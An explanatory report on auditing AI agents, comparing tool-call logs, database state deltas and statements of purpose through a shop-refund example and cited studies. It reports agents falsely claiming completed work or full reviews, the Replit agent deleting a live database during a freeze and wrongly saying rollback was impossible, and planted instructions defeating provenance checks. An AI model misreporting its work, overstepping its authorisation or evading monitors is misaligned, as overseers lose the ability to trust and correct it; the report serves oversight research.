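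The test shows that a list of changes to tracked files is a poor basis for undo. It is weaker evidence that Cordon is better than other methods, since Chen and colleagues wrote the five sequences themselves and didn't compare Cordon with a full file-system snapshot like those Planarian takes. Such a snapshot should also restore permissions and remove new files.

What Cordon does after a crash depends on how far the task had got:

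- If nothing had run yet, it cancels the task.
- If a command was partly done, it leaves the matter to a person.
- If it was still checking the task, it checks again.
- If it had started to commit, it finishes the job, provided the staged files still match a list it wrote beforehand. Otherwise it rolls back.

As with LogAct, half-finished commands are the hard case, and Chen and colleagues give the same reason, that the runtime can't prove how far the command got. Their caution may be excessive for a command that ran only in a copied folder with no network access, because deleting the copy would remove whatever the command had done. Cordon also resends a message from its outbox only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

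An outside action can't return a result while it is held back, a drawback that the file tests don't measure. If the agent needs the card processor's confirmation number for its report, it can't finish the report while the refund is waiting.

Waiting also helps only if the reviewer can see what would happen. Cordon would probably have to hold back the whole refund_payments call, because that one tool both chooses the customers and pays them. The reviewer would then see the rule for choosing customers but not their names. The shop could split the tool in two, one to list the matching customers and one to pay the customers on a given list. A reviewer could then check the list, including customer 212, before any money left.

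### Reversing an action with a new one

Once a refund has gone out, the shop can only offset it with another action. To recover the 40 dollars from customer 212, it would have to charge the card again. The customer might object or might have cancelled the card. Even if the charge succeeds, the customer's statement shows two purchases, one refund and one new charge, so the old state is not restored.

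The record has to identify what to reverse. Only the state delta lists the customers, and running the tool call's rule again might produce a different list. If the run stopped partway, the shop also needs to know which actions finished, as with Lomet's inverse operations in databases. For example, if the tool stopped after seven refunds, charging all 12 customers would take money from five who never received one.

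Undoing a step also requires an action that reverses it. In a durable workflow, a programmer writes that action in advance for each step. Planarian's proxy derives it from the saved rows. Balakrishnan and colleagues have the model choose the reversing action after the failure. Of the three methods, this one covers actions that nobody foresaw but gives the least assurance that the repair is right.

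### What no record can undo

Some effects can't be undone, even with a perfect log. The shop can send a second email to correct the first, but customers have already read the first one. An agent that sends a password or a medical file to the wrong person can't take it back. *L3M* lists changes pushed to another repository, requests to a website and commands that have already run as effects its undo can't reverse. Other people may also act on a change before anyone reverses it. If the agent wrongly marks an order as paid and the warehouse ships it, correcting the order's status doesn't bring back the parcel.

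Records can also become less useful for undo over time. L3M's saved file contents last only until Git deletes data that is no longer in use.

It is therefore better to check before an action runs whether it can be undone, and several of these systems do. Planarian refuses remote requests that it can't reverse, and Cordon holds back outside actions. L3M uses this check to decide which calls need review. In L3M, each part of the world that a tool can touch has a declared limit on how well the harness can undo changes there, and a tool is rated only as reversible as the least reversible part it can touch.

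L3M makes an exception for tools whose reach a person has limited in advance, for example to a list of approved websites. These count as "tame" and run without review even if nobody can undo their effects. A push to an approved repository is tame. A refund tool that could contact only an approved card processor would probably be tame too, although the 40 dollars would be just as hard to get back.

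## What can a reviewer verify from tool calls, and what from state deltas?

Suppose the shop's accountant checks the 12 refunds a month later. The accountant can't tell from the agent's tool call or the 12 new rows in the refunds table whether customer 212 should have received a refund. A fault may have charged customer 212 twice for one order, as it did the other 11 customers, or customer 212 may have bought two items at the same price and owed both payments. The tool call and the rows would be identical in either case.

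### Histories that look the same

Chen and colleagues give the general form of this problem in their paper on Cordon. They treat an agent's work as a history, a sequence of events that includes observations, decisions, tool calls, results, state changes and approvals. Anything that checks the agent has access to only part of the history, which they call a projection. Two histories H and H′ are indistinguishable to a checking mechanism M when their projections are equal:

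π_M(H) = π_M(H′)

If H is allowed and H′ is forbidden, M can't reliably decide whether the effect should go ahead.

This argument is about software that decides before an action takes effect, but it applies just as well to a person who reads a log afterwards. More care or time won't help an accountant judge refunds of this kind, and an accountant who approves or rejects all of them will get some wrong. The accountant needs more evidence, which in this case is the orders table.

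The missing evidence can also be a connection between events. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads application logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. Each call is reasonable by itself, but the message derives from the logs containing the key. A reviewer who has only the message, or only a list of separate calls, may not notice this. The decision about the message depends on every earlier event that influenced it.

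Chen and colleagues tested this with 45 tasks that each led to a forbidden effect when nothing intervened. Adapters modelled on existing defences, which check prompts, single calls or outgoing text, stopped 14 of the effects in time. Cordon stopped all 45 because it checks the whole task before releasing anything. The adapters were not the actual products, so the gap is only a rough guide to how those products would compare with Cordon.

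A reviewer also needs to know the rules that applied when the agent acted. In Chen and colleagues' model, whether an effect is allowed depends on the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy, and all three can change. If the shop introduced a 400-dollar cap on refund runs in May, April's 480-dollar run didn't break it.

### Rules that a record can't decide

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same problem through the fields of a log. When a program checks a record against a rule such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user", it can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. The third outcome means that further study of the same record would not settle the question, so it differs from a check that hasn't been done yet.

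Nian and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that a rule is undecidable if a field it needs is missing from the record of every step that could supply it. The proof is short, since deciding the rule takes all the needed fields. They call this "not a deep result" but a consequential one. For example, if a log's format has no place for approvals, a reviewer can't use it to decide any rule about approval, however many events it holds.

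Taken literally, the proposition claims slightly too much. Suppose the shop allows a refund run only if the owner approved it and the total is 400 dollars or less. The proposition implies that a reviewer can't tell from a record without approvals whether a run followed this rule, but a recorded total of 480 dollars already shows that it didn't. More precisely, the indistinguishability argument shows that a missing field matters when different values for it would lead to different verdicts. Here the verdict is the same whether or not the owner approved the run.

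Missing fields also cause false alarms. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The checker caught most of the attacks, but it also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs because the logs didn't show that somebody had approved them.

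### Covered and recoverable actions

An action can appear in a log without the log being much help. Nian and colleagues give the example of a database query that an agent logged without its arguments or the data it returned. They call the action covered but not recoverable, and they measure the two properties separately:

- Action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that have at least one field in the record.
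- Record fidelity is the share of the fields needed to reconstruct an action that the record holds, averaged over the covered actions.

Suppose a reviewer needs four facts to reconstruct the refund call, namely the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the user it acted for. OpenTelemetry's default record has only the tool's name. If every call in a run has such a record, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 25%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its monitoring product logs every tool call, but the accountant would still not know what rule the agent used to pick customers.

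These are two of ten measures in *Auditable Agents*, which come in pairs:

| The auditor's question | What Nian and colleagues measure |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Action coverage rate; record fidelity |
| In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record covers; amount of work in the phases it leaves out |
| Did the agent comply? | Share of rules that the record can decide; delay between a violation and the time the record reveals it |
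| Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain from the tool back to the person who started the task; average length of the chain recovered |
| Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Strength of protection against tampering, on a scale from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

The context measures cover retries, refusals and approvals. Suppose an agent tries to email a customer, a policy check blocks the message, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log has only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent it routinely or was working around the check. Both measures are needed because a run with 90% of its phases on record may lack one step or a thousand.

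If the record has no approval phase, neither context measure shows whether approval never happened or just wasn't logged. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but regard the problem as open.

They call a run auditable when seven of the ten measures meet chosen thresholds, but they give no guidance on choosing the thresholds. They also have not yet measured all five pairs on a single working system. Their framework covers only rules that a program can check. For it to cover customer 212's refund, the shop would have to replace "charged by mistake" with something like "two payments for one order number", and the record would have to include the order numbers. If no surviving record contains them, later analysis can't supply them.

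### Checking the procedure

Many rules concern how an agent did something, and a list of tool calls is the natural evidence for checking them. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes two runs of an agent that answers questions about a codebase. In one run, the agent searches the code, reads a file and then answers. In the other, it gives the same answer, word for word, without searching the code or reading a file. Neither run changes a file, so both state deltas are empty. Only the tool calls distinguish an answer based on the code from one the model produced from memory, which will be wrong if the code differs from what the model remembers.

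AgentLTL is a language for writing rules about such sequences. Three rules separate the two runs:

- The search must come before the answer.
- The agent must have read a file.
- Every name, path or number in the answer must have appeared in the result of some tool.

A program checks the rules without using a model, then scores the run by dividing the total weight of the unbroken rules by the total weight of all the rules. The designer chooses the weights, which strongly affect the score.

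The rule determines when a program can catch a violation. It can catch a forbidden call before the call runs, but it can catch a breach of "every search must eventually be followed by a citation" only after the agent's run ends, because until then the agent might still add the citation.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure that required 2 to 50 calls. Every model did worst on the overall order of the calls. A reviewer who sees only the delta between two snapshots cannot check that order, because the delta does not record it. Blocking an offending call with a warning improved compliance for five of the seven models.

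The rule about names and numbers depends on the tools' results, which can contain text written by an attacker. Shah and Kathrotia describe a replay experiment in which a single planted line defeated a simple check on where information came from, in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to use the harness's record to link each result to the call that produced it, and to ignore any statement in the text about its source.

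Even a perfect list of calls omits what happened inside the tools, and default settings can hide effects just as scripts and triggers do. If refund_payments has an optional argument for emailing customers that is on by default, the logged arguments won't mention email when the caller leaves it out. To find out about the emails, the reviewer would need the source code or documentation for the version of the tool that ran.

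### Checking the outcome

The benchmark *Agent-Diff* ignores an agent's tool calls when grading it. *Agent-Diff* argues that comparing the calls with an expected sequence penalises agents that reach the right result another way, and doesn't prove that an agent reached the right result.

In *Agent-Diff*, agents work with copies of Slack (chat), Box (file storage), Linear (issue tracking) and Google Calendar. An agent writes shell commands as if to contact the real service, and the test software redirects them to the copy. Each copy keeps its data in PostgreSQL tables, and every run starts with fresh tables containing the same data.

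To compute the delta, the software subtracts one snapshot of the tables from the other. Rows that appear only in the later snapshot are insertions, and rows that appear only in the earlier one are deletions. Subtraction alone would show an edited row as a deletion plus an insertion, so the software also matches rows by primary key and compares their columns to find updates.

Two language models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the tasks and the tests for each delta, and human reviewers then checked and edited the tasks. Each test specifies a kind of change, a table, conditions on the fields and an expected number of rows. For the shop, a test might require 12 insertions in the refunds table with an amount of 40 dollars. That test would pass with customer 212's mistaken refund included, because its expected count is also wrong. To catch the error, the test writer would need to know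 that the right number was 11, and preferably which 11.

*Agent-Diff* also requires that nothing else has changed. Every insertion, deletion or edit must match one of the tests or involve only fields that the task tells the software to ignore, such as the time of the last update. A single unexplained change fails the task and sets its score to zero, however many tests the agent passed. *Agent-Diff* points out that an earlier benchmark, τ-Bench, checked whether the database reached the desired state but not whether the agent had damaged something else.

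This rule would be hard to apply to a list of calls, where an unwanted change may have no entry of its own. The best argument for deltas is probably that a reviewer doesn't have to guess which kinds of damage to look for, because the delta includes anything unexpected.

The benchmark has 224 tasks, which need 1 to 24 calls each and 5.3 on average. Nine models from 2025 tried them without documentation for the services. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, with 88.1% of the available points and 76% of tasks fully correct, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, with 38.0% and 29%.

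In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise files into a "hub", a feature that Box had recently added. It tried an older feature instead, got empty responses, and reported that it had finished. The state delta showed that this report was false, though a reviewer of the closing message might have accepted it.

In another task, the agent must find two copies of a text file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled one, read the other, and add a tag to it if it mentions Argentina. The delta shows whether the agent deleted the right copy and added the tag, but not whether it read the file, since reading changes no row. An agent that skipped the reading and assumed the file mentioned Argentina would pass. One of AgentLTL's rules could catch the skipped read.

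*Agent-Diff* can also rely on conditions that a working business seldom offers:

- Nobody else changes the data during a run. In the shop, the employee's refund would count as unexplained and fail the agent.
- The software can save every table in full, including tables that belong to what would normally be another company.
- The copies leave out notifications and other internal effects of the real services, which the designers consider irrelevant to grading.

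A Slack message appears in the delta because the copy stores each message as a row. So whether a delta includes messages depends on which systems the snapshots cover.

### Six rules for the refunds

The table applies both kinds of evidence to rules that the shop might have. It assumes that the harness logs arguments and results.

| Rule | Can a reviewer check it from the tool calls? | Can a reviewer check it from the database's state delta? |
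|---|---|---|
| The refunds total 500 dollars or less | Only by trusting the tool's count of 12 | Yes, for the refunds in the shop's own table |
| The agent looks for earlier refunds before paying | Yes, if looking is a separate call | No, because looking changes nothing |
| Nothing changes outside the refunds table | No, because a trigger could change other tables | Yes, if the snapshots include every table and nobody else was writing |
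| Each customer gets one email | Only if the tool reports each email | Only if the tool adds a row for each email |
| The owner approves the refunds first | Only if the harness logs approvals | No, unless approvals are rows with a time |
| Only customers charged by mistake get a refund | No | No, because the orders didn't change |

To check the last rule, reviewers would need the orders table as it stood in April, but they couldn't learn that from either record.

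### 240 runs with planted faults

Shah and Kathrotia compared several kinds of record by planting faults in agents' runs and counting how many each kind revealed. They argue that many failures happen when the harness moves information, and that ordinary logs omit these moves. Examples are loading a web page into the model's context, shortening a long conversation (compaction), writing to long-term memory, and returning to an earlier state.

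They built a harness layer that records eight such moves, including tool calls. Each record identifies what went in, what came out, where the information came from, how far to trust it, and which approval applied. They ran it on 240 multi-step runs, 120 without faults and 120 with a fault. There were six kinds of fault, with 20 runs each:

- Hidden instructions arrived with outside content that gave a false source.
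- Compaction dropped one of the user's constraints.
- Merging memories removed the limits on how far to trust a claim.
- The agent reused an approval after a rollback.
- A rollback left old data in the model server's cache, the stored calculations that save the server from reprocessing a conversation.
- A helper agent exceeded its permissions or used untrusted data.

Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which leftover cache data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the discarded text was no longer in the request to the model. Neither a tool call nor a state delta would show this fault.

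| Record | Faulty runs detected | Fault-free runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, rule-based checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with checks by a model as well | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The tool log revealed the fault in 20 of the 120 faulty runs, and the OpenTelemetry spans revealed it in 28. But the spans also led to 42 false alarms, so most of the runs they flagged were fine. Shah and Kathrotia attribute the false alarms to missing approval records, which made legitimate privileged actions look suspicious. Those cases were undecidable from the spans, but the checker had to give a verdict anyway.

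The rule-based checks missed 10 runs. In all of them, compaction had dropped a constraint without dropping an identifier. A rule can compare account numbers or file names before and after a summary, but checking whether a paraphrase still contains "don't refund anyone twice" requires reading for meaning. A model did that here, which brought the total to 118.

Shah and Kathrotia then removed groups of fields from the full record and measured how often a backward search through it still found the exact step that went wrong:

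| Fields removed | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Links from each piece of information to its sources | 48.3% |
| Approvals, and links between saved states and the server's cache | 65.0% |
| Comparisons of text before and after the harness rewrote it | 83.3% |

Losing the links between events did the most damage. This agrees with the secret key example, where the list of events was complete but the connection between them mattered most.

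The comparison favours the full record, because Shah and Kathrotia placed the faults at the same boundaries that their layer records. A tool log has no field for a constraint lost in compaction, so it already follows from Proposition 1 that a reviewer can't use the log to tell whether one was lost. The 98.3% result shows that the fields work for the faults they were designed for, but it is weak evidence of how many of an ordinary agent's faults they would reveal. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that an agent steered onto an unlogged route remains an unsolved problem.

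They also didn't test a state delta. A delta might have revealed some of the memory faults and unauthorised actions, but it would have missed a dropped constraint unless the agent later broke it.

### What people notice

The checkers so far were programs. People have limited time, and they can overlook evidence that is in front of them.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that operates a web browser. The interface showed the agent's plan, each action, summaries and screenshots. In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. In one task, they and the agent compared annual passes with day tickets for a family visiting an aquarium, and they got it wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was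 that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

In the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand, and people judged whether a finished answer was correct. The flowchart emphasised the agent's steps. The citation version was a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and what it had assumed. People could always open the full trace.

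| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A sensible list of steps can thus make a reviewer more confident without making the result more likely to be right. The figures are rough because each summary came with its own three tasks, only one of which had a correct answer, and the times include thinking aloud.

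The specification is closer to a review of the outcome than the flowchart is, but it isn't a state delta. The researchers ticked a requirement when the trace showed it as met, even if the agent hadn't met it, so the summary was only as accurate as the trace.

The third study tested an improved interface based on the specification. People using it found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster than people using the original interface, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the wrong answer.

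Other experiments report large gains in accuracy from better displays. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people with experience of coding agents answered multiple-choice questions about ten recorded sessions. They got 76% right and took 99.7 seconds per question with the agent's ordinary logs, compared with 95% and 44.0 seconds with a diagram that showed the steps and marked failed ones in red. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, and the paper's display raised accuracy from 80% to 93% and saved time on all five types of question.

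A better display helps people find evidence that is in the record, so the questions probably explain much of the difference. In those two experiments, people had to work out what happened in the run or where it failed, and the answer was somewhere in the trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked whether the result was right, which could depend on a price the agent never found or a website it never opened.

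People have trouble catching errors that leave no visible sign, even when they can test the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, obvious failures or hidden defects. They were often highly confident when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and some found evidence of the defect but misread it.

Watching the agent work doesn't solve this either. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched, relying instead on reviewing the final output and on cues such as an unusually long run. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But their attention narrowed to the agent's path, and eight said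 they missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the live page. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises another comparison of ways to oversee such agents, in which the method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

Programmers have long reviewed state deltas as diffs, which list the changed lines of code. The available figures on AI-written changes mostly measure reviewers' effort. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on code written by people. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in late 2024 in which reviewers who were shown AI-written fixes for their comments spent 5.5% longer looking at a change. Engineers said they felt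 obliged to check the fixes as well. Neither figure measures whether reviewers caught more mistakes.

None of these experiments compared people who saw the tool calls with people who saw the state delta for the same run. The closest evidence is an incident in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Someone ordering a pizza had the agent add garlic puffs and fries. The person read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser, open in the same interface, held two.

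## How far can a reviewer rely on a statement of purpose?

The person who ordered the pizza believed the agent's account of the cart, although the cart itself was on the same screen. Statements of purpose invite the same mistake, partly because papers and products use the word "intent" for texts by different authors. Apart from the logs that use it for a tool call, the word can refer to any of these:

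| Text | Who writes it, and when | In the refund example | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user, before the work | "Refund 40 dollars to each customer we charged twice in March" | A later instruction |
| Plan | The model, before it acts | "Find the customers, refund them, then email them" | The calls that follow |
| Explanation of one call | The model, with the call | "Refund the customers whom the shop charged twice by mistake in March" | The call's arguments, and results the model has already seen |
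| Report | The model, afterwards | "All 12 customers who paid twice by mistake have their money back" | The calls, the state delta and the card processor's records |

An instruction is a request, so it can't be false, but it can be ambiguous, out of date, or given by someone with no right to give it. The plan, the explanation and the report are all claims written by a language model.

A reviewer who mistook the explanation for the owner's instruction would think the owner wrote the condition "by mistake", which the model added. Authorship is harder to trace when an agent passes work to a helper agent, because a model writes the helper's instruction too, and the reviewer has to go back another step to find what a person asked for.

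### What only a purpose can show

Without a statement of purpose, a reviewer couldn't tell that customer 212's refund, which ran without error, might be the wrong change. The model's explanation doesn't prove anything about the payments, but it is useful because it narrows the owner's instruction to double payments made by mistake. If the owner confirms that reading, the refund was wrong. If the owner wanted to refund everybody who paid twice, perhaps out of goodwill, the refund was right and the explanation was wrong. The reviewer can ask the owner which was meant, a question the instruction alone might not have raised.

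A purpose also groups calls that no single transaction covers. If the shop's tools paid and emailed customers one at a time, the run would take 25 calls: one to find the customers, 12 to pay them and 12 to send the emails. A run identifier would also group these calls, but it would cover both jobs if the owner asked for the refunds and a price change in the same conversation. With a purpose attached to each call, a reviewer can read the 25 entries as one piece of work. A call that exports the full customer list would stand out, because refunds don't require it. An agent could file that export under "refunds", so the reviewer still has to check that the calls fit the label.

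### How often agents misreport their own work

In all of this the reviewer uses the model's sentences as claims. It is riskier to use them as evidence, because a model may misstate what it read, what it did or why it did it. *MCAIR* (2026) defines one version of the problem. Let x be the user's instruction, τ the recorded run and R the agent's final report. The function φ_exec(x, τ) is 1 if the run supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task, and 0 if not. The function φ_report(x, R) is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies completion. The report is unfaithful when

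φ_exec(x, τ) < φ_report(x, R)

which means that the report claims a success that the run doesn't support. An agent that fails and admits it counts as faithful.

The most direct measurements compare what agents say they read with what they read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. Every model could take in all the files for a job at once, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. A program searched the recorded tool results for lines that occur in only one file, and counted a file as covered if at least one of its unique lines had reached the agent. Another model then compared the agent's final report with the list of covered files. Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects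 in the files to see how many the agents would miss.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left out files and disclosed it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left out files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left out files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents left out at least one file in 774 of the 1,140 runs. In 622 of those (80.4%), they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of helper agents. Agents with helpers covered every file more often, but they didn't report incomplete reviews any more honestly, and the Claude models reported them less honestly.

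The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, so an honest report isn't a sign of thorough work, though the reader does learn from it that somebody still has to look at the remaining files. The coverage test was also lenient. Among the runs that covered every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines, and their claims to have reviewed everything still passed.

These figures apply only to incomplete reviews, so they don't mean that four in five reports by agents are misleading. Smyth and colleagues also made the jobs large and scattered the evidence, because simpler jobs didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have skewed the comparison between models.

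Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined agents' claims about their actions in 9,876 recorded runs of simulated customer service. In one example, an airline's agent tells a passenger that it has refunded 686 dollars to the passenger's card, but the database has no record of the refund. The agents failed at their task in 1,730 runs. They claimed success in 616 of these and admitted failure in 753, and the other 361 were unclear. So the agents falsely claimed success in 36% of failures but in only about 6% of all runs. The 36% figure is relevant to somebody investigating a failure, and the 6% figure to somebody deciding how much to worry about a typical report.

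Advani classified the closing messages by their wording, and the classifications matched human judgement on 91.5% of 200 samples. The share of failures that agents presented as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but it tended to use that reasoning to argue that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

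AI laboratories now test for this themselves and publish some results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding traffic. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's reading of one of Anthropic's cards, reports that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest code summaries at a rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. A big improvement on one test of honesty evidently need not carry over to another, since in the file reviews Fable 5 claimed a complete review in 39 of the 53 runs where it had left out files.

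A new release does not always improve on the last in every respect. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. In some circumstances, it was more willing to say something it knew was false when the operator's standing instructions asked it to. A company that deploys an agent can therefore influence what the agent writes about its work.

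Human readers can be misled by such accounts too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes test runs by a newer Claude model that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. Based on the model's account of its solutions, peralice at first suspected a bug in the grader, but then found that the numbers in the model's description differed from those in its code, which changed what the solution did. peralice presents this as a tentative finding from a couple of days' work.

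Misstatements of purpose are harder to measure, because no list of files or table of refunds records a model's motive. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' written reasoning left out what had driven their answers. Monitors oversee an agent by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, and the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

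Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, although they didn't test this. If a grader can't tell finished work from a convincing report of it, training rewards the report, and an agent that admits a gap may score lower. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model. In response, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the reviews they didn't complete.

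### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change live systems. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run commands without authorisation, had panicked when its queries came back empty, and had ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. It also said that a rollback would not work.

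The agent's statement ruling out a rollback was false. A press report archived by the AI Incident Database quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune says that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", so the accounts differ about the method, but in both he got the data back. The agent's error may have been understandable. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that includes database changes but refers to the "development environment", whereas the deleted data was in the live system. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data might have stayed lost.

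Lemkin could test the claim about rollback by trying one, and the claim about acting without approval by comparing the agent's commands with his instructions. But nothing could confirm or refute the claim that the agent "panicked". In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026), about accusations that Claude was secretly spoiling users' projects, Breunig argues that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. The same seems true of this explanation, which the model wrote after the event, in answer to a question, and which resembles what a person in trouble might write.

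An investigator who recorded "panic" as the cause would also have had nothing to fix. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes that didn't depend on the agent's explanation of its actions: automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code.

### Turning a purpose into a test

Lemkin could refute the claim about rollback because it was specific. A statement of purpose can be just as testable if the model writes it before acting and gives the scope of the action and its expected effects. "Refund the customers whom the shop charged twice by mistake in March" is too vague for a program to check. A more useful version would be:

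> Refund 40 dollars to each customer with two payments for one order in March. Expected effects: 11 new rows in the refunds table, 11 emails, no other changes.

A program can compare this with the state delta. If the tool adds 12 rows, the comparison fails and somebody looks for the extra row. It would also fail if a trigger deducted loyalty points, which might be harmless, but the owner may not have known about it. The program would have to check the emails separately, against the tool's results or the mail service.

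The timing of the statement matters because a model that has already seen the result "12 refunds issued" can just write 12. The write-ahead rule solves this if the harness stores the statement safely before it runs the call. The scope matters because a vague claim can't be shown to be false. Smyth and colleagues could show that an agent reviewing a billing service hadn't read every file, but nobody could have shown that it hadn't reviewed the service "carefully". They also mention SPADE-Bench, a benchmark that scores how far an agent's tool calls depart from its declared plan.

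An agent can't always predict exactly which changes it will make, for example when it is looking for the cause of a fault. It could still state limits, such as "no changes outside the billing folder" or "no more than 20 refunds, none above 40 dollars", and a program could check those in the same way.

An agent can predict its changes exactly and still make the wrong ones. The agent in the example looked for two payments of the same amount, so it would have predicted 12 refunds, and the delta would have contained 12. A match between the statement and the delta shows that the agent did what it set out to do. To find out whether that was what the owner wanted, a reviewer has to compare the statement with the instruction and the orders. A specific statement helps with this too, because an owner who reads "two payments of the same amount" before any money moves can object that many items in the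 shop cost 40 dollars, so equal payments may be for different items.

### Checking what a call assumes

Tool calls also contain claims that nobody has written down. A command that runs the script reproduce.py assumes that the file exists. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, built a program that finds such assumptions in a coding agent's calls and checks them against the actual workspace before the call runs. For a proposed action a and a workspace in state s, they define

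H(a, s) = { p | p ∈ φ(a), ψ(p, s) = false }

Here φ(a) is the set of things the action assumes, and ψ(p, s) is the result of checking assumption p in the workspace. If H contains anything, the call depends on a false assumption.

StateMirror intercepts each call at the harness. It analyses the command, including any Python code it would run, and lists the files, packages, functions and arguments that the call needs. Then it looks for them without changing anything. In one example, an agent's script imports DVC from the package dvc. The package exists but has nothing by that name, so StateMirror warns the agent before the script can crash. If StateMirror can't work out what a call needs, or can't check for it, it lets the call through.

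False assumptions are common. In 4,398 recorded runs, Shan and colleagues found them in 9,595 of 120,801 calls, or about 8%. They then tested StateMirror on 2,508 actions that people had labelled by hand, 1,401 of which rested on a false assumption:

| Method | Share of warnings that were right (precision) | Share of false assumptions found (recall) | F1 | Median time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
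| StateMirror | 0.940 | 0.722 | 0.817 | 1.5 ms |
| Best of three language models used as judges | 0.694 | 0.535 | 0.604 | 17.7 s |
| Flagging every extracted assumption without checking it | 0.579 | 0.979 | 0.728 | 0.75 ms |

Flagging without checking beats the language model on F1 only because more than half of the actions in the test were faulty, so a method that flags nearly everything scores well. Comparing that method with StateMirror is more informative because both start from the same list of assumptions. Checking those assumptions against the workspace raised precision from 0.579 to 0.940. StateMirror was also accurate in live use, where faulty calls are much rarer. It gave 50 warnings for 3,829 actions, and 46 of the calls it warned about failed when they ran.

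StateMirror, however, checks only whether a call can run as written, not the call's purpose or what it changed. In 79 tasks where it blocked faulty calls, agents took 15.8% less time but solved the same number of tasks, 48, as they did without it. A similar program applied to the refunds could confirm that the refund_payments tool exists and accepts a month and an amount, and it would then allow the refund to customer 212.

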